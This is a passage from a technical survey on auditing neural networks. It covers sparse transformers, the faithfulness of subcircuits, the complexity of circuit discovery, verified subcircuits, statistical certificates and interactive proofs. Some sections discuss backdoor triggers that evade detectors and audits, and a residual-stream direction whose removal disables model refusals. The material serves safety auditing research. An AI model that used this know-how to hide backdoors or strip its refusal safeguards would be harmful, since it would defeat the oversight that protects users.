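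Whether an auditor can trust these descriptions depends on what the developer runs. If the program stores only the short description, it cannot contain an additional weight. If it stores the full matrix and the developer says that most entries are zero, the auditor has to check the zeros. The earlier network whose output weights were all 0, except perhaps for one, is a counterexample for sparsity. The other two assumptions fail in the same way. Changing a single entry of a matrix can raise its rank from 10 to 11. And if the program stores a separate copy of the filter for each position, one copy could differ from the rest.

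A short description doesn't make a network easy to analyse either. The earlier network that encodes a 3-SAT problem is hard to check even though it is sparse, with at most five nonzero weights per clause.

### Transformers trained with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether sparsity makes language models easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

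They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched each model for the smallest set of nodes that still performs well when every other node is frozen at its average activation. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which the model passes information. In the sparse models, these subcircuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights between nodes) as in dense models that predicted code equally well.

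The subcircuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The main components of this subcircuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so an auditor would have to examine 32 more weights to learn what else they do.

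Other tasks had less tidy subcircuits. The one that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two uses six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217 edges. They thought this mechanism would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance. Each of the three subcircuits they studied took about a day of a researcher's time to interpret by hand.

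Reading the bracket subcircuit revealed a failure. The model measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal. The complete model did close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Reading a few weights can therefore help an auditor choose which inputs to test.

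It is harder to use such a subcircuit to certify that a model has no failures. Freezing the other nodes at their averages shows that the subcircuit is sufficient on the task's prompts while those nodes stay frozen. It doesn't limit what those nodes can do when they take their real values on other prompts, so the auditor would also need the kind of bound described above. Gao and colleagues also say that freezing nodes this way is an imperfect test of whether a subcircuit reflects what the model does.

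For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves its predictions and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a challenge. Kimi K3 has more than ten thousand times that many weights.

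### When a small subcircuit misleads

*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, gives reasons to doubt that the subcircuits describe what the models do. The post confirms that sparse models usually have smaller subcircuits, using similar models trained on simple stories. But the same search found a subcircuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A model trained on ordinary stories has no reason to contain a mechanism for this, yet about 30 nodes were enough to get it right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

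In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names in a sentence. The author searched for subcircuits using only sentences that named one man and one woman. On those sentences, a subcircuit can succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 found a subcircuit that performed well enough, and many of these were wrong on nearly every sentence with two men or two women. The full model gave the correct answer an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it could not have relied on the same shortcut.

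Part of the explanation is a normalization step that rescales a transformer's internal values. Removing most nodes makes the values smaller, and the rescaling then magnifies whatever is left. With the rescaling held at the full model's level, subcircuits had to be much larger to reach the same performance. The post criticizes the search method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. For an auditor, though, the result means that a small subcircuit with a plausible explanation may not be evidence about the whole model, even a sparse one.

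An auditor could try to understand each nonzero weight instead of searching for subcircuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set sampled weights to 0 one at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules to describe those places, such as "inside a quotation". A rule counted as successful if restoring the weight only where the rule applied removed at least three-quarters of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere removed at most one-quarter.

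In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that worked reliably on new text. The figure was 9.6% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in another dense model. Sparse models clearly do better, but roughly 85% or more of their nonzero weights still lack such a rule. Many of these weights have very little effect individually, but an auditor would still need to put an upper bound on their combined effect.

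### Making an existing model sparse

Because training sparse models takes so much compute, an auditor might prefer to make an existing model sparse. The simplest way is to remove its least important weights, but this may not help. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained the rest. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the classifier's decisions about that object to a fixed standard. In the dense model, these sets contained 15% of the model's 74,160 nodes on average. In the main comparison, the sets were slightly larger in the sparser models. They contained about a third or a ninth as many weights, but only because the whole model had fewer weights.

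In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each dense weight matrix they studied with the product of two sparse ones. At equal accuracy, the resulting subcircuits generally had fewer edges than those from the other methods they compared. They tested models with up to 27 billion weights, but replaced only one matrix at a time in all except the smallest model.

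The product only approximates the original matrix. A certificate for the replacement would apply to the original model only if the auditor could also bound the difference between them. By default, the method minimizes the error on a sample of ordinary text, so the error may be largest on unusual inputs, the kind an attacker is likely to try.

If the developer deploys the modified model, the auditor doesn't need to worry about this difference. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes one such method, which trains a finished model further so that a chosen behaviour depends on a smaller subcircuit. It makes a cut only if the model keeps both the behaviour and its general performance on held-out data. The resulting subcircuits are small enough that an auditor can test every subset of their components, which is usually impossible. But the method makes only one behaviour at a time easier to examine,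 and the auditor has to know in advance which behaviour matters.

A model can also have many weights but use few neurons on each input. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active at a time. In 14 of 15 examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its predicted next word, and the median was 12. The loss in capability seems modest. They estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons overall to predict text equally well.

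These small numbers apply to one input at a time. Another input activates different neurons, and identifying the eight most active ones requires calculating the values of all 8,192. So an auditor who did the calculation themselves would still need the incoming weights of every neuron.

### Networks that resemble earlier ones

The remaining assumption is about where a network comes from. If an auditor has examined thousands of similar networks and learned what the harmful ones look like, a quick look at the next one may be informative. This mainly saves computing time and effort in working out what the weights do, and doesn't set a general limit on how many weights the auditor must read.

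In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read the weights of tiny transformers, which had about 2,000 weights each, and answer questions about them. Its training set contained about 4,400 of these transformers. Many had harmless defects, such as dead neurons or unusually strong attention weights, but none had a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give an answer of the attacker's choice whenever a certain trigger appears in the input.

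Kabra and colleagues then tested whether it could find backdoors anyway. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored network than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. When the trigger was always the first word of the input, the model scored 0.93. Across four kinds of backdoor, including faint ones and ones designed to avoid detection, it scored 0.81. Its lowest score was 0.74, for backdoors with the trigger at the end of the input, which mostly bypass the attention weights. It still did better than simple statistics of the weights. The best of these scored 0.93 on triggers at the start but only 0.45 on the faint backdoors, worse than guessing.

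These results are impressive for a detector trained without examples of backdoors, but they don't amount to certification. With triggers at the start, it caught 94% of backdoored networks at a setting that also flagged 20% of clean ones. If 1% of 10,000 networks had such a backdoor, the detector would flag 94 backdoored networks and 1,980 clean ones, and 6 of the 7,926 networks that passed would still have a backdoor. Passing the test would therefore reduce the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.08%, which is useful if the network comes from a population like this one.

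An auditor can't check this assumption from a single network. It may be reasonable if the developer is honest and trains all its networks in a similar way. But an attacker who knows the detector can choose the kind of backdoor the detector is worst at finding.

A network's behaviour can change greatly while the summary statistics of its weights stay the same. If we swap the two output weights of the original three-input network, it contains the same numbers, with the same average, largest value and norm, but it now outputs 1 on six of its eight inputs instead of none. A detector that takes each weight's position into account could notice the swap. Kabra and colleagues' model receives this information, but it also reads every weight, and they say that feeding in full weight matrices this way becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

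## Small subcircuits inside a large network

Interpretability researchers often trace a behaviour to a few components of a network. Gao and colleagues, for instance, found that 12 nodes were enough for one of their sparse models to close a string with the right quotation mark. An auditor who reads a small subcircuit like this can safely ignore the rest of the network only if the rest can never change the outcome. Researchers who search for subcircuits usually try to establish a much weaker claim.

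### What it means for a subcircuit to suffice

A subcircuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it reproduces the network's output on its own. Researchers must still assign values to the other components, which is called patching. They can use 0 (zero patching), each component's average value (mean patching) or the values the components take on another input.

In the original three-input network, which never outputs 1, setting both hidden gates to 0 gives an output of 0 on all eight inputs, so the empty subcircuit, which contains neither gate, is sufficient. In the altered network, the empty subcircuit is wrong only on (0, 0, 1), so an auditor who left out that input would conclude that neither hidden gate matters. Claims that a network never does something are especially prone to this problem, because an empty subcircuit reproduces any sample in which the forbidden output doesn't appear.

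The value of a sufficient subcircuit to an auditor depends on what the agreement covers:

- Agreement on sampled inputs means that the subcircuit and the network gave the same output, or nearly the same, on the inputs somebody tried.
- Agreement on a region means that they do so on every input in a continuous range, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel.
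- Agreement under all allowed replacements means that the output stays the same whichever values the other components take, out of all those they can reach on some region of inputs.

A subcircuit can agree with the network on every input under zero patching and still fail when the auditor allows other replacement values. For example, if we keep only h₂ in the original network and set h₁ to 0, the output is always 0, which is correct. But if we run the network on (0, 0, 0), where h₂ is 0, and give h₁ the value 1 that it has on (0, 0, 1), the output becomes 1. An auditor who only sets h₁ to 0 cannot detect that the network relies on h₂ to cancel h₁.

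### What counts as minimal

A subcircuit is more useful to a human reader if it contains nothing unnecessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to distinguish four versions of this requirement. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components, v₁ to v₆, with the values x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. Here ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network outputs the exclusive or of all six values, which is x₂ because the repeated values cancel.

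| Kind of subcircuit | Requirement, besides being sufficient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | All six (v₁ is essential, v₆ is not) |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient subcircuit has fewer components | v₁ |

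The locally minimal example is larger than it needs to be, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which suffices alone. No component or group of components can be removed from the subset-minimal example, yet it shares no component with the smallest subcircuit. An auditor who found v₂ and v₄ would report that the network computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), and one who found v₁ would report that it copies x₂. Either mechanism is enough to produce the output, and finding one doesn't rule out the other.

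### How hard the search is

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computing time such searches take. They considered feedforward networks with any number of layers and treated each neuron as a component. Their questions were either local, about one or a few given inputs, or global, about all possible inputs.

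| What the auditor wants to find | Local question | Global question |
|---|---|---|
| At most u neurons that suffice | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most u neurons that carry over the output of another input when patched with its values | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most u neurons that include a member of every sufficient subcircuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
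| Whether the output always stays the same when up to k neurons from a given group are removed | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| A quasi-minimal sufficient subcircuit | Polynomial time | Open |

"NP-complete" means that the problem is NP-hard but that a proposed answer is easy to check. For a single input, an auditor can check a proposed subcircuit by running it once. The global question is whether some subcircuit agrees with the network on every input, so even checking a proposal may require a search over all inputs. This combination of "some" and "every" puts it in Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems one level above NP. The classification has a practical consequence. An auditor can translate a local question into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, which often works well, but there is probably no efficient translation for the global question. (The prefix "co" in the fifth row means that counterexamples,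 rather than positive answers, are easy to check.)

A sufficient subcircuit can be hard to find even when the auditor knows it is small. An auditor who knows that five neurons suffice can try every group of five, but a network of 1,000 neurons has about 8 trillion such groups, and allowing a sixth neuron multiplies the number by about 166. A fixed-parameter algorithm would avoid this problem. Its running time could grow very quickly with the size of the subcircuit, but it would grow with the size of the network only as a fixed power, the same for every subcircuit size. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists for finding sufficient subcircuits unless a standard conjecture is false. Their result holds even if the network also has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights. They did not limit depth and width together, because that would limit the size of the whole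 network and make the question trivial.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much either. Under similar conjectures, no efficient algorithm can always find a sufficient subcircuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or as close to it in percentage terms as the auditor likes.

The robustness question in the fifth row has a more useful exception, which applies when the auditor suspects only a small group of neurons. A computer can then try removing every combination of them, which takes about a million runs for 20 neurons and one input. Checking all inputs is also feasible if the network has few of them. An auditor can therefore establish that a handful of named neurons don't matter. This is harder to establish for all the neurons outside a subcircuit, because they may make up nearly the whole network.

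Quasi-minimal subcircuits are easy to find by binary search. If the output is right with all the neurons in place and wrong with none, then removing them one after another in a fixed order must at some point turn a right output into a wrong one. To find a neuron where this happens, the auditor removes the first half of the neurons. If the output is still right, the search continues in the second half, with the first half still removed; otherwise, it continues in the first half. With a million neurons, this takes about 20 runs.

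Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some mixed results in interpretability research. A popular method by Arthur Conmy and co-authors tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those that hardly affect the behaviour. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the harder problems in the table, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal subcircuits. The subcircuits it finds may therefore contain unnecessary parts or fail on inputs outside the sample.

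These are worst-case results, and trained weights may have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues leave that possibility for future work.

### Proving that a subcircuit matches the network

Hadad and colleagues use existing verification software to prove agreement on a whole region. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden condition on the output, and tries to prove that no input in the range leads to that condition. Since sufficiency involves both a network and its subcircuit, they first combine the two into one larger network:

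1. Copy the subcircuit and fix the missing components at constant values, such as 0.
2. Feed the same input to the copy and to the full network.
3. Ask the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ, anywhere in the region.

To cover replacements, they run the copy on a fixed reference image and the full network on any input in the region. The copy's missing components take the values they have in the full network's run. The verifier must then prove that the copy's output stays within δ of the full network's output on the reference image.

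If an auditor has a proof that a subcircuit's output scores stay within δ of the full network's on a region of inputs, they could analyse the subcircuit and draw conclusions about the network on that region. For example, if δ is 2 and the subcircuit's score for a forbidden output never exceeds 5 on the region, the full network's score for that output never exceeds 7 there.

Hadad and colleagues tested this on four small image classifiers of the kind used in an annual verification competition. The components were neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolutional filters in the other three. For each network, they drew 100 batches of images and searched for one subcircuit per batch. They compared subcircuits that matched the network on the sampled images to those the verifier had certified for every image in a small neighbourhood of the samples.

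| Classifier | Components, sampling only | Share that hold in the neighbourhood | Components, with proof | Time per subcircuit, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

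The searches based on sampling took less than a second, but most of the subcircuits they found disagreed with the network on some image close to the samples. Adding one to three components fixed this. These networks therefore did have small sufficient subcircuits, but the sampled images did not contain enough information to identify them.

The results for replacements were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the subcircuits found with zero or mean patching held up under all the replacements in the test, depending on the network. The verified subcircuits averaged between 5 and 66 components, about as many as the others, and took between 3 and 90 minutes each. For MNIST, they were slightly smaller, with 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20.

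An auditor of a large language model could not do this today. The best verifiers can handle networks with about a million weights, and Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the remaining challenges. The guarantee also holds only within the chosen region, which covers only slight changes to particular images.

Nor does the method reduce the number of weights the auditor's computer has to read. The combined network contains the entire original, and the verifier processes all of it. The adversary argument suggests that this is unavoidable without further assumptions, since an unread weight outside the subcircuit might still change the output. The saving comes afterwards, when a person who wants to understand the behaviour in that region can study 16 neurons instead of the whole network. (In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify something else, namely that the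 components they select stay the same when somebody changes a few of the example images.)

### When adding components cannot do harm

The verified searches start with the full network and try removing its components one by one, leaving each one out if the remaining subcircuit still passes the test. This greedy method can end with a larger subcircuit than necessary, as the original three-input network shows under zero patching. Suppose the search tries removing h₂ first. Without h₂, the network outputs 1 on (0, 0, 1), so the search keeps h₂. It can then remove h₁ and ends with h₂ alone, although the empty subcircuit would also have passed.

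The search goes wrong here because adding a component can break a sufficient subcircuit. The empty subcircuit passes, adding h₁ makes it fail, and adding h₂ as well makes it pass again. A test is monotone if every enlargement of a passing subcircuit also passes. Hadad and colleagues prove that for a monotone test, the greedy method always finds a subset-minimal subcircuit.

They also show how to obtain a monotone test. The subcircuit must agree with the network on a region of inputs, under all replacements from a region at least as large. The test must also allow replacement values to be mixed freely, with some components taking their values from one input and some from another. This works because a component that joins the subcircuit starts to compute its own value instead of receiving a replacement. If that value was already among the permitted replacements, the proof has covered it.

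In the three-input network, no single input makes h₁ equal to 1 and h₂ equal to 0. The stricter test allows this combination anyway, which makes the output 1, so only the subcircuit with both gates passes. This is reasonable, since the network is harmless only because the two gates cancel.

A monotone test also makes it possible to prove that no smaller subcircuit passes. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a set of components such that every passing subcircuit contains at least one of them. They prove that the smallest passing subcircuit is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set. By definition, every passing subcircuit contains a member of every blocking set. Conversely, suppose that a subcircuit contains a member of every blocking set but fails the test. By monotonicity, every subcircuit inside it fails too, so every passing subcircuit must include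 a component outside it. The components outside it therefore form a blocking set, but the subcircuit contains none of them, which is a contradiction.

Small blocking sets are often enough to give a useful bound. If three blocking sets don't overlap, for example, every passing subcircuit needs at least three components. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets with up to three members and used a solver to find the smallest set that includes a member of each. A network with 100 components has 166,750 groups of up to three to check, compared with about 10³⁰ possible subcircuits. In some of their runs, the greedy method found a subcircuit the same size as this bound, which proves that it was the smallest possible. In others, the subcircuit it found was larger than the bound.

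### Counting interventions instead of gates

He et al. study subcircuits through experiments in which an auditor replaces some internal values, records the result and repeats this until the evidence is strong enough. They measure the auditor's work by the number of interventions and require that the certificate be wrong with probability at most α.

They measure how informative the interventions are by an information distance, D*. This is the average evidence that one intervention provides against the closest rival mechanism, meaning the one that would make the claim false while producing the most similar results. If the auditor can choose between several kinds of intervention, D* assumes the best mix of them. Any certificate that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs at least this many interventions on average:

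ln(1/α)/D*

If D* is 0, some rival is indistinguishable from the truth, however many interventions the auditor makes. For example, an auditor who observes only outputs cannot tell the feedback network from the feedforward chain, because their outputs follow the same law. If the auditor also records one internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to tell them apart with odds of 20 to 1.

For a numerical case, suppose an auditor wants to certify that a certain set of components carries an answer from one run to another in more than 90% of cases. The true rate is 94%, and the closest rival has a rate of exactly 90%. Each success is 0.94/0.90, or about 1.044, times as likely under the true rate as under the rival. Each failure is 0.06/0.10, or 0.6, times as likely. The average evidence is therefore

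D* = 0.94 · ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 · ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the auditor needs at least 293 interventions on average. The auditor multiplies the ratios together as the results come in and can stop when the product reaches 20. If the claim is false, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

A real auditor doesn't know the true rate or which of many sets will work, and must use interventions to find out. In a small recurrent network with these rates and 42 candidate sets, He and colleagues' certificate took a median of 1,280 interventions. When the best rate was only 2 percentage points above the threshold instead of 4, the lower bound rose to about 1,260 interventions and the median to 5,810. The number of interventions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of this gap.

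The number of interventions needed to certify a claim depends on how far the claim is from being false, not on the number of gates. He et al. needed 777 interventions to certify a set of attention heads in a model with 7.6 billion weights, but 14,093 for a set in a model with 360 million, because the smaller model's set cleared the 90% threshold by less.

### Two kinds of claim about subcircuits

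An auditor can prove the existential claim that some set of at most three heads suffices by finding one such set, but must rule out every smaller set to prove the universal claim that no smaller set suffices.

For an existential claim, the number of candidate sets hardly matters. He and colleagues weight candidates in the order their search proposes them, giving 1/2 to the first, 1/6 to the second, 1/12 to the third and so on. The weights add up to at most 1. If the third candidate is the one that works, its evidence has to reach 20 × 12 = 240 instead of 20. In the example above, this raises the lower bound from 293 interventions to about 536. Equal weights for 10²⁶ possible sets would raise the bound to about 6,100.

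To certify a universal claim, an auditor must rule out every candidate, so the interventions needed for each one add up. He et al. give an example with four candidates whose success rates are 75%, 60%, 40% and 10%, where the claim is that none of them reaches 90%. At α = 0.05, ruling them out takes at least 32, 10, 4 and 2 interventions, or about 48 in total. In simulations, an auditor who had to learn the rates along the way needed between four and five times as many. Having several candidates doesn't increase the strength of evidence needed for each. If the claim is false, at least one candidate reaches 90%, and the auditor can wrongly certify the claim only by ruling out that candidate.

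### Audits of seven language models

He and colleagues applied their certificates to seven language models from three families, each with between 360 million and 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were to identify who receives something in a sentence, name the capital of a country, or answer a multiple-choice question. Not every model did every task, so there were 16 combinations of model and task.

Each intervention uses two prompts with different answers. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the answer "John". The auditor runs the model on one prompt but, at the last word only, replaces the outputs of a chosen set of attention heads with their outputs on the other prompt. The intervention succeeds if the model ranks the other prompt's answer higher.

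For each combination, a search proposed sets of heads and a pilot study estimated how often they worked. Before making the first live query, he and colleagues registered their claims and a predicted range for the number of interventions each would need. They audited 223 claims of the form "at most k heads suffice", at thresholds from 50% to 98%, and certified 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range, which was meant to contain it 80% of the time. An auditor can therefore estimate in advance how many interventions such a claim will need.

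The certificates are more reliable than the usual practice of testing many sets on a batch of prompts and reporting the best result. When an auditor compares hundreds of sets, a few will look better than they are by luck. In six smaller models with known success rates, He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point. The usual method accepted such claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts per set and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their certificate accepted none in 3,600 audits.

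The 220 certificates took about 340,000 live interventions in total. The searches and pilot studies before them took about 8 million more, so a certificate requires few interventions mainly when the auditor already knows where to look.

Certifying that no single head, or no pair of heads, suffices took far more interventions than certifying that a particular set does. He and colleagues certified 118 of these universal claims, and those at the 90% threshold alone took more than two million interventions. For one model with about 500 million weights, certifying that three heads suffice for recalling capitals took 100 interventions. Showing that no single head suffices took another 800, and ruling out all 56,280 pairs took 114,148.

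That is only about two interventions per pair, because most pairs of heads have almost no effect. A failed intervention is up to ten times as likely for a useless pair as for one with a success rate of 90%, so two failures in a row can give a ratio of 100, well above the 20 required. But the number of sets grows so quickly with their size that even two interventions per set soon become too many. The same model's 336 heads form about 6.3 million sets of three and 4.4 × 10¹⁸ sets of ten.

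### Equal accuracy, different subcircuits

An auditor can't predict the size of a subcircuit from how well a network performs. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, the smallest sufficient set had two hidden units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Larger models don't necessarily have larger subcircuits. In three models from the same family, all at least 99.9% accurate at recalling capitals, the task takes exactly three heads at 500 million weights, two at 1.5 billion and three at 3 billion. In an older model, the number of heads needed for a 95% success rate went from two to three and back during the second half of training, with little change in accuracy. The size of a subcircuit also depends on the success rate the auditor requires, so a report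 that "two heads carry this behaviour" means little unless it states that rate.

### Which claim a safety property needs

Suppose an auditor certifies that three heads suffice for a task and that no smaller set does, and someone then adds a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase. If none of the auditor's prompts contains the phrase, the backdoor stays inactive during a second audit. The same three heads carry over the answer at the same rate, so the auditor would issue the same certificates. But a safety claim such as "the model never gives the attacker's answer" would be false.

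The universal claims in these audits don't protect against this because they concern the minimum number of heads needed to carry an answer. Certifying a safety property requires a different universal claim, that nothing outside the subcircuit can produce the forbidden output on any input. Even if there were time to test every set of heads, the tests wouldn't establish this, because each one measures an average over ordinary prompts.

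The proofs by Hadad and colleagues come closer, because they cover every input in a region and every permitted replacement without listing them one at a time. If such a proof covered all possible inputs, the auditor could read the subcircuit and ignore the rest of the network. But obtaining that proof can be as hard as the original audit. Suppose the auditor wants to certify that a network never outputs 1. The obvious subcircuit to propose is the empty one, which always outputs 0. Proving that it agrees with the network on every input is the same as proving that the network never outputs 1.

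Existential claims are more useful for showing that a network is unsafe. In the adversary argument, finding one nonzero output weight was enough to prove a violation, but ruling out a violation required reading every output weight. Similarly, one weak point is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. He and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream (a fixed pattern across its numbers) that a model's refusals depend on. In five models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, they certified that such a direction exists using 120 to 200 live queries per model. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests. To certify that no such change disables the safeguard, an auditor would have to rule out every direction and every other way of altering the model.

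## Proofs supplied by the developer

The verification software that Hadad and colleagues used took up to 90 minutes for a single small subcircuit. A developer has more computers than an auditor and usually wants the audit to succeed, so the developer could run the verification and hand over a proof. The auditor would then only have to check the proof, without having to trust the developer.

### Reading the proof instead of the network

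In an interactive proof, a prover with a lot of computing power answers questions from a verifier with little. Here the developer is the prover and the auditor is the verifier, who picks the questions at random. An honest developer can convince the auditor of any true claim, and a dishonest one has only a small probability of convincing the auditor of a false claim.

In a probabilistically checkable proof, the developer writes down the whole proof and the auditor reads a few randomly chosen positions, with no conversation between them. An ordinary proof can't be checked this way, because one wrong line in a million can make it invalid. The developer therefore writes the proof in a redundant code that spreads any mistake over many positions. For example, we can write two bits a and b as the four bits 0, a, b and a ⊕ b. Any change to a or b then alters two of the four. For k bits, the same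 code has 2^k positions, and the encodings of any two different messages differ in exactly half of them. By the PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, a developer can rewrite any efficiently checkable proof so that the auditor needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. Interactive oracle proofs combine conversation with these random checks. The developer sends several messages, and the auditor reads random positions in each, as *Fast Reed-Solomon Interactive Oracle Proofs of Proximity* explains.

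The auditor reads these few positions from a specially written proof, not from the network's gates. The proof is usually longer than the network's description. Suppose a developer deploys a network with one harmful weight but writes a valid proof about a network without it. The proof passes, and an auditor who has read only part of the deployed network will probably miss the difference, as in the adversary argument. To confirm that the proof is about the deployed network, the auditor has to read all the weights or find a substitute for doing so.

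### Counting the bad inputs

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, lets a developer prove exactly how many inputs make a circuit output 1, or that none do.

The developer and the auditor first turn the circuit into a polynomial that gives the same results on 0s and 1s but also accepts other numbers. They replace "y and z" with yz, "not y" with 1 − y, and "y or z" with y + z − yz. They do all arithmetic modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it.

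Take the circuit "x₁ and not x₂" and the prime 7. The polynomial is g(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂). The circuit outputs 1 only on (1, 0), so the correct count is 1. With an honest developer, the protocol goes like this:

1. The developer claims a count of 1 and sends the polynomial g₁(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), which works out to X.
2. The auditor checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 0 + 1 matches the claimed count. The auditor then picks a random number from 0 to 6, say 3, and computes g₁(3) = 3.
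3. The developer sends g₂(Y) = g(3, Y) = 3 − 3Y.
4. The auditor checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 3 + 0 matches the 3 from before, and picks another random number, say 5. The value g₂(5) is −12, which is 2 modulo 7.
5. The auditor evaluates the circuit's polynomial at (3, 5). The result, 3 × (1 − 5) = −12, is also 2, so the auditor accepts.

If the developer falsely claims a count of 0, the true g₁ would fail the auditor's first check, so the developer has to send a different polynomial, such as the constant 0. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false polynomial matches the true one for at most one of the seven numbers the auditor might pick (here 0). If the auditor picks 3, the developer must defend the false claim that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) is 0, and again has to send a false polynomial. If this is also the constant 0, it matches the true polynomial, 3 − 3Y, only at Y = 1. If the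 auditor then picks 5, it computes 2 in the last step instead of 0 and rejects. Over both rounds, the auditor accepts the false count with probability at most 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/7, or about 27%.

A larger prime lowers this probability. For a formula, which is a circuit whose gates each feed only one other gate, the probability is at most S/p, where p is the prime and S is the number of times inputs appear in the formula. The prime should also exceed 2ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs, because otherwise a count of p would look like 0. For 100 inputs and S = 1,000,000, a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰ keeps the probability of a successful lie below 10⁻²⁴.

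The auditor can certify a claim about all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs in time proportional to the size of the formula. The developer, however, has to add up about 2¹⁰⁰ terms, and there is probably no fast way to do this in general, because deciding whether the count is 0 is NP-hard. With 40 inputs and a million gates, the developer would need about 10¹⁸ operations, which a large company could carry out.

The auditor still has to evaluate the polynomial once, in the last step, and this takes an arithmetic operation for every gate. Sum-check therefore saves the auditor an exponential amount of time but does not reduce how much of the network the auditor must read.

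### Networks with many layers

When several gates use the same gate's output, the degree of the polynomial can double with every layer, making the developer's messages too long. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) solves this by going through the circuit one layer at a time. The developer first claims a value for the output. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about the layer before, and is repeated until it reaches a claim about the input, which the auditor can check alone.

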